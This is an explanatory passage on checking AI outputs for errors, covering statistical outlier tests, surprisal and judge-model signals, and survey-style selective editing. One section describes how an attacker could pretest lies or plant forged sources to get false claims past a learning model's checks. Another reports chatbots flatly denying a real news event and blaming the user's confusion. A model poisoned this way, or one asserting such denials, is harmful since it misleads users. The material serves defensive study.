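A better approach is to add a third group, for genuine exceptional orders. Suppose the company's records show that 0.5 percent of invoices are for such orders and that their amounts are spread as widely as the errors. Almost every invoice far from the usual amount is then either an error or an exceptional order, in a ratio of 2 to 0.5. The chance of an error therefore cannot exceed 80 percent, however large the amount is. For these invoices, the amount does little to distinguish errors from exceptional orders, so the company needs other evidence.

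### Supplier, season and quantity

Many outliers look unusual only because of what a check compares them with. Suppose a gas supplier bills about €500 a month in summer and €2,000 in winter. A €2,000 bill in January is 4.6 standard deviations above a typical summer bill, and the contamination model would give it a 99 percent chance of being an error. Compared with a bill of €1,900 from the previous January, it is only 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the chance falls to 0.4 percent.

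Better comparisons can catch more errors as well as remove false flags. For example, a €2,000 bill in July would be within the supplier's range for the year but an outlier among July bills.

Di Zio and Guarnera's model allows for this because the mean can depend on other known values. They predicted each firm's labour cost from its turnover. For invoices, the most useful known value is often the quantity ordered. A net amount of €16,000 is ordinary for an order of 2,000 cartons but an obvious outlier for an order of 20.

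Every extra condition leaves fewer values to compare. Thompson and Sigman suggest grouping firms by size within each industry, but they found that transforming the ratios to reduce skew made the bounds too wide to use in groups of fewer than about 30. Statistics Canada's *Outlier Detection*, a guide to its editing software, sets a minimum of 3 values for the Hidiroglou-Berthelot method but recommends at least 10.

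Even 10 values give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the logs are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation will typically be off by about a quarter. If the company estimates 0.3 but the true figure is 0.37, it will calculate a 90 percent chance that a total of €1,594 is an error, when the true chance is 41 percent. A supplier that bills monthly provides 12 invoices a year, but only one for January. The company can estimate the seasonal pattern from all its gas and electricity suppliers together, and the usual amount from each supplier's own invoices.

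### Errors by a factor of 1,000

The eight largest errors in the Swedish test were all unit errors. The form asked for thousands of kronor, but seven figures were 1,000 times too large, presumably because the businesses had answered in kronor. The eighth figure was 54 and should have been 54,000. These eight errors accounted for 99.6 percent of all the changes.

AI systems can make the same error when they ignore a table heading such as "in € thousands". They can also confuse number formats. On a German invoice, "1.250" means 1,250, so a system that reads the point as a decimal point makes the amount 1,000 times too small.

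The validator can recognise a unit error by dividing a value that looks too large by 1,000, or multiplying one that looks too small, and testing whether the result would be ordinary. Testing whether the ratio to last month's value is close to 1,000 is less reliable, because the true value may have changed too. Six of the Swedish figures were 1,000 times too large and had a December figure in the right unit for comparison. Their ratios to the December figures ranged from 260 to 1,029, so a rule that flagged ratios between 500 and 2,000 would have missed one.

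The carton order fails this test, as it should. Dividing €19,200 by 1,000 gives €19.20, far below the usual €480. But dividing by 100, to correct for a dropped decimal point, gives €192, which is low but possible, so the company still needs to know the quantity.

A check has to compare an unlikely number with something that the same mistake has not affected. Thompson and Sigman point out that a ratio stays normal if both of its values are in the wrong unit. Quantities are useful because a mistake about currency units doesn't change them. Last month's amount is useful only if somebody has checked it, because a business can make the same error twice, as the Swedish business did.

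Correcting unit errors first, as de Waal and colleagues recommend, also keeps them from inflating the contamination model's estimates of *p* and *ω*.

### How much history a check needs

These methods suit AI systems that repeatedly produce the same kind of number, such as invoice totals, meter readings or monthly sales figures. The history should consist of confirmed values. If it consists of the system's own unchecked outputs, a repeated misreading becomes the usual value, and the validator will flag the first correct value.

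A correct but unusual value can also distort later comparisons. If the carton supplier's invoice returns to €480 the month after the large order, its ratio to the previous month is 0.025, and a check based on that ratio will flag an ordinary invoice. Using the median of several past months avoids this. Statistics Canada's software has a separate code for values that are unusual but not extreme enough to count as errors. It leaves them in the data but excludes them when it estimates replacements for other values.

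The Hidiroglou-Berthelot method needs most of the period's values before it can calculate the median ratio, but a validator may have to check each invoice as it arrives. Di Zio and Guarnera note that their model can instead use estimates from an earlier period. But the company has to update *p* when it changes its AI model. If the share of errors falls from 2 to 0.2 percent, the chance that a total 4 standard deviations out is an error drops from 90 to 46 percent.

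Neither method can handle zeros or negative numbers, because their ratios and logarithms are undefined or misleading, so the company needs a separate rule for items such as credit notes. For values that can be negative, Thompson and Ozcoskun set bounds based on the distance from the median to each quartile. They flag values below *Q*₁ − *k*(*m* − *Q*₁) or above *Q*₃ + *k*(*Q*₃ − *m*), where *m* is the median and *k* is 3 or 6.

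A new supplier has no history. The company can compare the supplier's first invoice with those of similar suppliers, but the bounds will have to be wide, and a purchase order or price list is better evidence. Many AI outputs do not belong to any series. If an assistant writes that a bridge cost €40 million or that a medieval town had 9,000 inhabitants, there are no past values of the same quantity from which to calculate a median or standard deviation. Costs of similar bridges might give a rough range, but somebody first has to decide which bridges are similar.

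## Asking a language model whether a claim is plausible

When there are no past values to compare with a claim, such as that a bridge cost €40 million, a company can ask a language model whether the claim is plausible. The model's training text probably included some about bridges. The company can also use the probabilities the model calculates as it processes or generates text. Either way, the model can only compare the claim with evidence in its prompt or with what it learned in training, which may be wrong, out of date or lacking the relevant facts.

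### Probability, agreement and verdicts

One signal is the probability that a model gives to the words of a claim. Researchers usually convert it to surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over the claim's *n* tokens:

*s* = −(1/*n*) × [ln *P*(token 1) + ln *P*(token 2) + … + ln *P*(token *n*)]

Suppose a model has read "The bridge cost" and gives the next tokens, "€", "40" and "million", probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.9. The average surprisal is 1.57 nats per token. If the bridge actually cost €43 million and the model gives "43" a probability of 0.002, the true claim has an average surprisal of 2.34. The true claim therefore looks less plausible than the false one, perhaps only because writers like round numbers. Surprisal measures how expected the wording is, which can be low even when a statement is true.

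A second signal is how well the model's answers agree when the company asks it the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The idea is that a model will usually repeat an answer it has learned, while invented answers will vary.

Researchers often rate such signals by their AUC (area under the curve), also called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer. For example, suppose three errors score 9, 7 and 2, and three correct answers score 5, 3 and 1. The error scores higher in seven of the nine pairs of one error and one correct answer, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A perfect signal has an AUC of 1 and a useless one has 0.5. Below 0.5, errors tend to get lower suspicion scores than correct answers.

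An AUC is different from a hit rate, which also depends on where the company sets the bound and on how common errors are.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions, repeating each question three times. When a model's wrong answers varied, disagreement among its answers was a good indicator of error, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96. When the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer, the AUC was only 0.34 to 0.55. For example, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the correct answer was football.

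Part of this gap is inevitable, because the researchers used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. But a smaller gap remained when they instead measured differences in wording or meaning across the full responses. Repeated errors accounted for 16 to 77 percent of the questions a model got wrong, depending on the model and the question set. Agreement therefore measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

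The third signal is a judge model's verdict on whether a claim is true. The judge can be a separate model or the one that wrote the claim, and its prompt contains the claim and any available evidence. A verdict is easier to use than a surprisal of 2.34, but it is also model-generated text. Without evidence in the prompt, the verdict, like surprisal, depends on what the model learned in training.

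### Impossible and improbable sentences

A plausibility check on free text should at least separate impossible events from rare ones. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested whether people and models make this distinction in *Shades of Zero*. They wrote 70 phrase beginnings, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each four endings. They asked 149 people to sort the phrases into categories and another 50 to rate each event's likelihood from 0 to 100.

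| Category | Example: "baking a cake inside…" | Answers that matched the category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People did not always agree on what was possible. They called 7 percent of the improbable events impossible and 12 percent of the impossible events improbable. They also gave impossible and inconceivable events almost the same ratings, although they could usually tell the two categories apart.

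The researchers then measured the surprisal of each ending in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In all five models, average surprisal was lowest for probable endings and rose through improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate these categories, so the models had learned more than which words occur together. When the researchers tested OLMo-7B at different stages of training, the difference between improbable and impossible events appeared later than the others.

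These averages do not give a reliable cut-off for a single sentence. Surprisal varied widely among the impossible events, although people rated nearly all of them close to zero.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, set a harder test by choosing sentences in which an impossible ending fits the topic better than a possible one. They gave models pairs of sentences that differed in one word and counted how often the possible sentence had the higher probability. The models came from ten families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, mGPT, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen, SmolLM, XGLM and Yi. The example endings in the table complete "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…", and the scores cover 154 English pairs of each kind.

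| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Range across models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 96–100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% | 98% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% | 79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% | 79% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% | 31% |

Every model scored below 50 percent in the last row, which is worse than guessing. Of the two, only a guest could discover a cure, but "medication" fits the topic of disease. In Mandarin, the scores on this kind of pair ranged from 22 to 50 percent.

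Larger models did no better on the hardest comparison. Michaelov and colleagues also tested ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at different points in training. Scores on the other comparisons generally rose with training, but scores on the hardest one stayed at about chance or below. Gemma 2 9B scored 17 percent on it, while the older and slightly smaller Gemma 7B scored 41 percent.

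A validator that ranks statements by probability may flag a true statement and accept an invented one, which is a serious weakness in a check for rare truths. A strange but true event may involve a person or object that seems out of place, while an invented detail often fits its topic well.

However, the study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something that only a living thing can do. Both studies also measured the probability of sentences, and a model may still answer correctly when asked directly whether a medication can discover a cure. The newest models in either study date from 2024, and the percentages may not apply to current models, which are far more capable. A company that can see its model's token probabilities can repeat the tests, because both teams published their materials.

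### Lies, new facts and updates

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) studies a model that keeps learning from what its users tell it. Such a model needs to accept new facts and reject lies, and it often can't look up the answer.

The researchers used three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They built a stream of short claims of several kinds:

- **New facts:** 400 true statements about invented people, such as a person's birthplace, profession or instrument. No model could have learned these in training.
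- **Lies about invented people:** similar statements with a wrong value.
- **Lies about known facts:** false versions of real facts that the model already ranked correctly. These came from CounterFact, a collection that pairs facts with false alternatives.
- **Updates:** 100 known facts that had changed in the world of the experiment, so that the false alternative was now true.

In the main tests, lies made up 30 percent of the new facts and lies combined.

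Some learning methods select the most surprising inputs because these are likely to be new, but lies about known facts are surprising too. After learning this way, the main model preferred 99 to 100 percent of these lies to the truth. Choosing the same number of claims at random was slightly safer, as the model then preferred 89 percent of the lies.

The researchers therefore tested another measure, which they call the prior-conflict gap. It compares the claim with the answer that the original model gives by itself:

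*g* = *s*(claim) − *s*(model's own answer)

Suppose the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.9 as the completion of "The company has its head office in". A user claims that the office is in Bergen, and the model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.0005. If each name is one token, the gap in log probability is ln(0.9/0.0005), or 7.5. If the user instead claims that an invented person plays the cello, the model might give "cello" a probability of 0.05 and its top answer, "piano", 0.2. The gap is only 1.4 because the model doesn't give any answer a high probability.

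The system held back every claim with a gap of at least 6, which means that the claimed answer was about 400 times less probable per token than the model's own. On a fresh set of claims, this rule had the following effect in the three models:

| Type of claim | True? | Share held back |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Yes | 17–20% |
| New facts about invented people | Yes | 27–33% |
| Lies about invented people | No | 29–34% |
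| Lies about known facts | No | 71–81% |
| Updates of known facts | Yes | 67–84% |

The gap separated lies about known facts from new facts with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83. It could not separate lies about invented people from new facts, because the model had no knowledge of these people for a lie to contradict. In a larger sample of 424 lies about known facts and 500 updates, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. If the company in the example had moved to Bergen last month, the claim would be true but would have the same gap of 7.5 as a lie.

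Metales and Grabenheinrich also tested a signal that used only the model's confidence in its own answer, not the claim itself. It separated lies about known facts from new facts about as well as the gap did, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88. The comparison shows that both signals were mostly detecting whether a claim was about something the model had already learned.

The wording of a claim also affects the gap. After "The profession of X is", the models gave much higher probability to answers that began with "a", so a true claim could look less plausible when written with "nurse" than with "a nurse". Allowing for such variants changed where the bound should be but did not improve the AUC.

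Even an AUC of 0.83 can come with a low hit rate when lies are rare. The smallest model held back 76 percent of the lies about known facts and 27 percent of the new facts. With equal numbers of each, its hit rate was 74 percent, meaning that 74 percent of the claims it held back were lies. If only 5 percent of claims were lies, the hit rate would fall to 13 percent. Raising the bound to 8 would hold back only 14 percent of the new facts, but also only 54 percent of the lies.

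The gap also offers little protection against someone who has the same model and can test lies in advance. Only 23 percent of the lies about known facts had a gap below 6, but an attacker could send just those. With phi4 as the judge, the share of submitted lies that passed both checks would rise from 2.6 to 11.5 percent.

### What judge models accept

phi4 was one of two judge models that the researchers ran on a local computer. It has 14 billion parameters, and the other, Llama 3.2, has 3 billion. Each judged about 3,300 claims. The prompt asked for a strict fact-checker, added a source if one was available, and stated that the source was correct. The judge had to answer "True" or "False".

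| Type of claim | phi4 accepted | Llama 3.2 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about known facts | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lies about invented people | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| New facts with a source | 99% | 65% |
| New facts without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Updates with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Updates without a source | 4% | 1% |

The judges were good at rejecting lies. But phi4 rejected 99.5 percent of the lies about invented people and also every true statement about them that had no source. When it rejected an unsourced claim about an invented person, the rejection was almost no help in deciding whether the claim was false, because it meant only that phi4 had nothing to confirm the claim with.

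Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger judge, behaved similarly. It had sources for half of the invented people and approved only about 2 of roughly 170 lies in each run. It also rejected about 198 of roughly 390 true claims, almost exactly the ones without a source.

The prompt probably made this worse because it didn't let the judge answer that it could not tell. "False" covered both claims that the evidence contradicted and claims that nobody could check. A company can add "not enough evidence" as a third answer, but it needs to test whether its judge uses it.

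The prompt is a less likely explanation for the results on updates. The judges rejected 60 to 70 percent of these updates, even though they saw a source that supported the claim and the prompt told them the source was correct. They apparently gave more weight to what they had learned in training than to the source. This is the worst case for a rare truth, because the judge rejects the claim even though the company has found the right evidence.

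### Letting a source overrule the model

Metales and Grabenheinrich responded with what they call an evidence route. If the gap was large enough to hold back a claim, the system looked for a trusted source. If the source gave the same value, the system accepted the claim without querying the judge.

The first test used a simulated judge that was right 90 percent of the time. With only the judge and the gap, the main model learned 24 percent of the updates. With the evidence route, it learned 98 percent when every true claim had a source and 62 percent when half of them did.

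When half of the claims had sources, the model learned 47 percent of the updates with phi4 as the judge and 46 percent with Llama 3.2, compared with 19 and 23 percent when the judge decided alone. Lies fell from 23 to 9 per 1,000 learned claims with phi4, and from 21 to 5 with Llama 3.2. All the remaining lies had got past the judge, and none had come through the evidence route.

That last result follows from the design, since the researchers had assumed that no trusted source would support a lie. They then dropped the assumption by planting matching sources for some of the lies about known facts. In these runs, the simulated judge on its own let in 41 lies per 1,000 learned claims.

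| Lies with a planted source | Lies admitted by the evidence route per run | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23 |
| 10% | 4 | 35 |
| 30% | 18 | 65 |

At 30 percent, the evidence route made the system worse than having no route. The model also came to prefer 29 percent of the lies about known facts to the truth, instead of 8 percent. When 30 percent of the sourced updates came with an old source that still gave the previous value, no lies got in, but the share of updates learned fell from 63 to 48 percent.

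The safety of this route therefore depends on how hard its sources are to forge. In the carton example, a purchase order in the company's own system is good evidence for the €19,200 invoice. A copy of the order attached to the supplier's email is much weaker evidence, because anyone who forged the invoice could have forged the attachment too. Adding more sources doesn't help if they all copy one false report.

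### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A few hours later, Wired asked several chatbots why it had happened. According to its article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that it then suggested causes for the user's supposed confusion, such as "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation".

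Anthropic's chatbot Claude also first answered that it had no information about such an event and that none had happened as of January 2025, when its training data ended. But it then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. Google's chatbot also got the news right.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gives more reason to blame ChatGPT's decision about whether to search than its old training data. Claude's training data was out of date too. When the center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in that time.

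The search engine Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that any reports of it probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. A spokesperson told Wired that Perplexity's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, such a flag can lead the system to use less computing power on an answer. If that happened here, a plausibility check caused the error, because the extraordinary event made the question look suspicious and so it got less checking when it needed more.

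A model can reasonably rate a claim like this as improbable, since most claims that a president has been captured are false. The mistake was to present that estimate as a fact about what had happened that morning. The answer "I have no record of this, and my information ends in 2024" would have been accurate and would have given the user, or another program, a reason to search.

### A construction accident that a detector rejected

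Searching the web does not always stop a checker from rejecting a rare but true claim. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with two checkers based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One examines a video's images and text for signs of fabrication, and the other searches the web for evidence. A small trained model then combines their results.

One video in the Chinese test set reported that a man had fallen at a construction site and that a steel rod had gone through his armpit and out at the back of his head. The accident was real, but the content checker called it "a highly improbable scenario" and judged the video fake. It did so even though its instructions included the rule that, without signs of technical manipulation, "content cannot be deemed false solely based on implausibility".

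The other checker searched for phrases such as "Construction Site Rebar Accident News", found no matching report and took this as evidence that the video was fake. But the accident may have had little coverage in English, or local reports may have used different words. A failed search is strong evidence against an event only if reports of a real one would almost certainly have turned up, as they would for the capture of a president but probably not for an accident at a building site.

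In the English test set, the content checker rejected a real video about President Biden partly on the grounds that its date, 29 February 2024, did not exist, although 2024 was a leap year. A few lines of ordinary code can check without error whether a date exists, so there is no reason to leave that check to a language model.

In the study, the reliability of a rejection by both checkers depended heavily on the videos. Both checkers called 149 videos in the Chinese set fake, and 139 of them were. In the English set, they agreed on 107, and only 53 were fake. One reason is that 56 percent of the Chinese test videos were fake, compared with only 33 percent of the English ones. The checkers also used the same underlying model, so they could easily make the same mistake. The small trained model corrected 41 of the 54 false alarms in the English set, which shows the value of training on examples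 with known answers.

### The case for judge models

Judge models are still useful despite these failures. The video system was right about 86 percent of the videos in the Chinese set and 87 percent in the English set. Without the checker that searched the web, its accuracy fell to 80 percent in both. In the tests by Metales and Grabenheinrich, real judge models rejected at least 94 percent of the lies, and phi4 accepted nearly all new facts that had a source. A range or ratio rule could not have done this with ordinary sentences.

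Judges are most convincing when they compare a claim with evidence instead of recalling facts. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a judge this way in *OpenHalDet*, their benchmark of 16 methods for detecting false answers across 17 data sets. They gave GPT-4o-mini the reference answers and had it label each response as correct or incorrect. The detectors had to work without the reference answers.

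The benchmark includes a model judging its own answers, but does not test a separate judge model. The table gives the AUC of five detectors on answers by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Signal | Answering questions | Writing summaries | Calling tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
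| Model's true-or-false verdict on its own answer | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

All five detectors provide some information, but none is close to reliable on summaries. Their ranking also changes with the model, so a company cannot choose a detector from a single published score. On questions answered by Qwen3-8B, the model's verdict on its own answer had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the probability of the answer.

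The trained classifier did best in each column, but it needs labelled examples and access to the inside of the model, which companies that use a commercial model usually don't have. Agreement works with any model but takes more computation, because the model has to generate several extra answers (five in the benchmark).

A signal that takes little compute can still save work when it is used to decide which claims need a closer look. When Metales and Grabenheinrich checked the gap first and sent only the remaining claims to the judge, calls to the judge fell from about 661 to 374 per run. But even with the evidence route, about 180 claims per run still needed review, and the researchers did not measure what that review would cost.

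## Choosing which flags people review

If a validator raises 1,000 flags a day and each takes five minutes to review, a company needs more than ten full-time reviewers. Survey offices long accepted this kind of workload because they believed that more checking produced better data. But in their 1997 chapter *Editing of Survey Data: How Much Is Enough?*, Leopold Granquist and J. G. Kovar argued that such thorough checking was usually unjustified and could even bias the results.

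### The case against reviewing everything

By 1997, many evaluations had shown that the gain in quality from more checks and recontacts did not justify the cost. Granquist (1997), in *The New View on Editing*, summed up the old belief as "the more and tighter the checks and recontacts, the better the quality". Statistics Canada calls editing probably the most expensive single activity in a survey or census. Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that editing takes up to 20 percent of production resources.

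Reviewers spend much of their effort checking correct values. Statistics Canada's hit rates for query edits are often only 20 to 30 percent, so reviewers look at three to five flags for every error they find.

Reviewers can also replace correct values with wrong ones. Statistics Canada warns that people often mistake changes for corrections, and that editing can eventually introduce as many errors as it removes. For example, a reviewer who usually sees carton invoices of about €480 and has 200 more flags to check may wrongly change the genuine €19,200 order.

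A low hit rate doesn't prove that a check is wasteful. If one flag in four points to a real error, and an error costs €1,000 on average, reviewing four flags saves about €1,000. But the average can be misleading when a few errors are very expensive and most are trivial.

Greenberg and Petkunas (1986), in *An Evaluation of Edit and Imputation Procedures*, studied six lines of business, such as car rental and scrap metal, in the US Census Bureau's 1982 censuses of retail, wholesale and service businesses. They ranked the values that the Bureau had changed by the size of the change. For nearly every question, about 5 percent of the changed values accounted for over 90 percent of the total change. Many of these businesses had answered in dollars when the form asked for thousands. The exceptions were department stores and, in some cases, the number of employees, which the form did not ask for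 in thousands.

Later papers have overstated this result. Garcia, Gajcowski and Jennings (2007), in *Selective Editing Strategies for the U.S. Census Bureau Foreign Trade Data*, cite it as showing that 5 percent of the erroneous units were responsible for 90 percent of the published estimates. That cannot be right, because among car rental firms, for example, all the changed sales figures together made up only 2.9 percent of the final total.

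Greenberg and Petkunas also ranked the changes after the Bureau had made them, whereas someone deciding what to review has to predict which values will need large corrections. With perfect predictions, reviewers would have had to check that 5 percent to achieve 90 percent of the change, and with real predictions they would have to check more.

### The case for thorough review

Greenberg and Petkunas judged that the vast majority of the Bureau's changes were warranted. They also warned that changes with little effect on national totals could have a larger effect on the figures for smaller areas.

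Oliver and Thompson (2007) give a stronger defence in *Measuring Edit Efficiency in the Economic Directorate of the U.S. Census Bureau*. They studied a 2003 survey of wholesalers in which analysts resolved every flag by hand. The Bureau changed only 238 of the 4,819 reported sales figures, but those changes lowered estimated total sales by more than 90 percent, to about $2.2 trillion.

Most of that reduction came from correcting a few businesses that had reported in the wrong unit, which Oliver and Thompson say a computer could easily do. When they left out changes by a factor of 9 or more, the other corrections still lowered total sales by 27.3 percent. This is better evidence for thorough review, because a review of only the most extreme values would have missed those corrections. The analysts also made few trivial changes, altering only six sales figures by less than 10 percent. Oliver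 and Thompson found no evidence of "wasted effort", although they thought fewer rounds of review could have produced comparable quality. The survey also had few enough flags for analysts to examine each one, whereas many companies will have too many.

Cutting review by size alone can be risky. In *A Generic Tool To Assess Impact Of Changing Edit Rules*, Silva, Bucknall and colleagues describe how the UK's Office for National Statistics stopped applying its rules to firms with a turnover below £250,000 in an annual business survey. Among caterers that received the short questionnaire, the number of flagged records fell by 45.7 percent. Each small firm had little influence on the estimates, but an internal study found that their combined errors could make the estimates substantially worse if nobody checked those firms at a later stage.

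### Selective editing step by step

Selective editing tries to keep the corrections that matter and skip the rest. It has four steps:

1. Local score: for each doubtful value, multiply the risk of an error by its influence on the result.
2. Combined score: merge the local scores of a record into a single number.
3. Threshold: send every record with a higher score to a person.
4. Separate path: let software accept or correct the remaining records.

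Suppose a validator has flagged three invoices. The amount at stake is the expected size of the error if there is one.

| Invoice | Chance of error | Amount at stake | Score | Order of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | €20 | 18 | Third |
| B | 23% | €9,000 | 2,070 | First |
| C | 50% | €300 | 150 | Second |

Invoice B comes first for review, even though it is the least suspicious and is probably correct, because leaving it unchecked would cost €2,070 on average, compared with €18 for invoice A. If a review costs €25, reviewing invoice A costs more than it can be expected to save.

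Older scores often estimate influence without estimating risk. Ilves and Laitila (2009), in *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing*, give the general form as

score = *w* × |reported value − expected value|

where *w* is the survey weight, roughly the number of units in the population that the record represents. With a weight of 1 and an expected total of €480, the carton order of €19,200 scores 18,720. It would have the same score if the purchase order had already confirmed it, because the formula treats the whole difference as a possible error.

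García and Bartha (2012), in *Score Functions for Selective Editing of the US Census Bureau Trade Data*, add a measure of suspicion. They use the Hidiroglou-Berthelot method to measure how unusual a shipment's unit price is, then multiply this by the shipment's possible effect on the total for its type of goods. The resulting ranking is useful, but a probability of error, such as the one from the contamination model, fits the first step better.

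Most records contain several values, so the second step has to combine their scores. Suppose one invoice has four doubtful values that score 40 each, and another has one value that scores 100. Adding the scores ranks the first invoice higher, at 160 to 100, while using only the highest score ranks it lower, at 40 to 100. Adding makes sense if a reviewer who opens an invoice will check all its values. But if a single dropped decimal point made all four values doubtful, adding counts the same problem four times.

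Arbués, González and Revilla (2010), in *A Class of stochastic optimization problems with application to selective data editing*, derive a combined score mathematically. They look for the method that requires the fewest reviews while keeping the expected squared error in each published total below a chosen limit. If they ignore the way errors in different records can offset each other, the solution is to review record *i* whenever

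*λ*₁*D*₁ᵢ + *λ*₂*D*₂ᵢ + … + *λ*ₚ*D*ₚᵢ > 1

Each *D* is the squared error that the record is expected to contribute to one of the *p* totals. Each *λ* is a weight, calculated from past data, that reflects how much that total's limit restricts the choice.

The limits depend on good estimates of the errors. In a test on a monthly survey of about 13,500 businesses, one version of the method with the strictest limit selected about 400 businesses a month, but the remaining error was two to three times the limit.

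For records below the threshold, the software should still handle a flagged value according to the kind of rule it broke. The software can reread the page after a hard flag, but it should keep a value that broke only a soft rule and send a policy flag to whoever can approve the payment.

### Machine-learned scores at Statistics Spain

Barragán and colleagues work at Statistics Spain, which calculates risk and influence from its own past corrections. Their general score is the expected size of the error:

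*s* = *d* × E(|raw value − true value| given *Z*)

Here *d* is the survey weight, E means the expected value, and *Z* is everything the office knows about the record. For an amount, the score splits into three parts:

*s* = *d* × (probability of an error given *Z*) × (expected size of the error if there is one, given *Z*)

With a weight of 1, this is the calculation in the invoice table. A category such as an occupation is either right or wrong, so the error has no size and the score becomes

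*s* = *d* × (probability that the category is wrong given *Z*)

To estimate this probability, the office uses a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The office trains it on past records that have both the raw value and the value after review, so the model learns which combinations of answers tended to come with an error.

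The first pilot used the Spanish part of a European health survey. The doubtful value was a person's social class, which the office derives from occupation. The model used the other answers that reviewers rely on, including age, education, economic activity and job situation. Staff first reviewed 5,000 records without any selection. The half with the highest scores contained about 75 percent of the records with errors.

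A random half would have contained about 50 percent of the errors, so the scores helped. But a quarter of the errors were still in the half that the model scored as safer. Statistics Spain completed the editing later, when it checked the survey's totals. A company that uses each output immediately may have no such later check.

After each batch, the office added the newly reviewed records to the training data and retrained the model. Retraining lets the model adapt, but if people review only high-scoring records, the model gets few new examples of errors it scored too low and may keep missing them.

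A second pilot covered turnover in a survey of service companies. One model estimates the probability of an error, and another, trained only on records with errors, estimates its size. Companies that leave turnover blank need a separate model, because there is no reported value to compare with the true one. Barragán and colleagues report that reviewing the highest scores first made editing more efficient, but note that the field still needs a standard measure for comparing such rankings.

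These methods require an office to keep its raw values. If a company overwrites each wrong total with the corrected one, it destroys the examples a model could learn from.

### Choosing the threshold

Survey offices usually choose a threshold by replaying an old survey in which people reviewed everything. They start with the raw data, substitute the reviewed values in order of score, and recalculate the total after each substitution. The distance from the final result is the pseudo-bias:

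pseudo-bias = |total after partial review − total after full review| / total after full review

It is called "pseudo" because the fully reviewed total may itself be wrong. The office stops where further reviews barely change the total.

That point varies widely. In 2004 trade data, García and Bartha found that it came after the top 36 percent of records for exports of brown rice and after the top 14 percent for stainless steel scrap. A threshold that works for one type of document may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

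Sometimes reviewers should prioritize errors that damage individual records over errors that distort a total. In the Bank of Spain's survey of household finances, for example, an omitted house or business can spoil a family's whole record. Forteza and García-Uribe (2025), in *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data*, trained a model to predict which interviews had problems serious enough for the bank to call the household again. The model used about 275 variables, including the interviewer's experience, the time spent on each section and words in the interviewer's comments.

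To choose a threshold, they used the measure

*F* = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall)

Precision is the hit rate, and recall is the share of serious cases that the model catches. A higher *β* gives recall more weight. The table shows the threshold that maximises *F* for four values of *β*, averaged over ten test samples.

| *β* | Threshold | Interviews sent to review | Hit rate | Serious cases caught |
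|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 10% | 52% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 25% | 37% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 40% | 30% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 57% | 25% | 84% |

The last row has the lowest hit rate but catches the most serious cases. A manager who judged the check by hit rate alone would choose the first row and miss more than two thirds of them.

With a fixed threshold, the amount of review work varies. In one test sample, the threshold of 0.14 sent 53 percent of interviews to review, compared with an average of 40 percent. A company with a fixed number of reviewers can instead have them review the highest-scoring outputs in each batch until their time runs out. If it has to decide on each output immediately, it needs a threshold and some spare reviewer time for busy days.

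### From survey totals to individual harm

The results on totals do not apply directly to AI outputs. A survey office wants an accurate total, so two errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Arbués and colleagues point out that a good selection will tend to leave such pairs unreviewed. But if an AI system overstates one supplier's invoice by €500 and understates another's by €500, both suppliers are paid the wrong amount even though the company's total spending is correct.

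Large errors can also cancel in surveys. The estimated bias in the total is then zero, but the figures for the industries or regions that contain the errors can still be badly wrong. Silva and colleagues therefore add up the sizes of the missed errors regardless of direction, which gives €1,000 instead of zero for the two invoices. A company that replays old data to choose a threshold should do the same.

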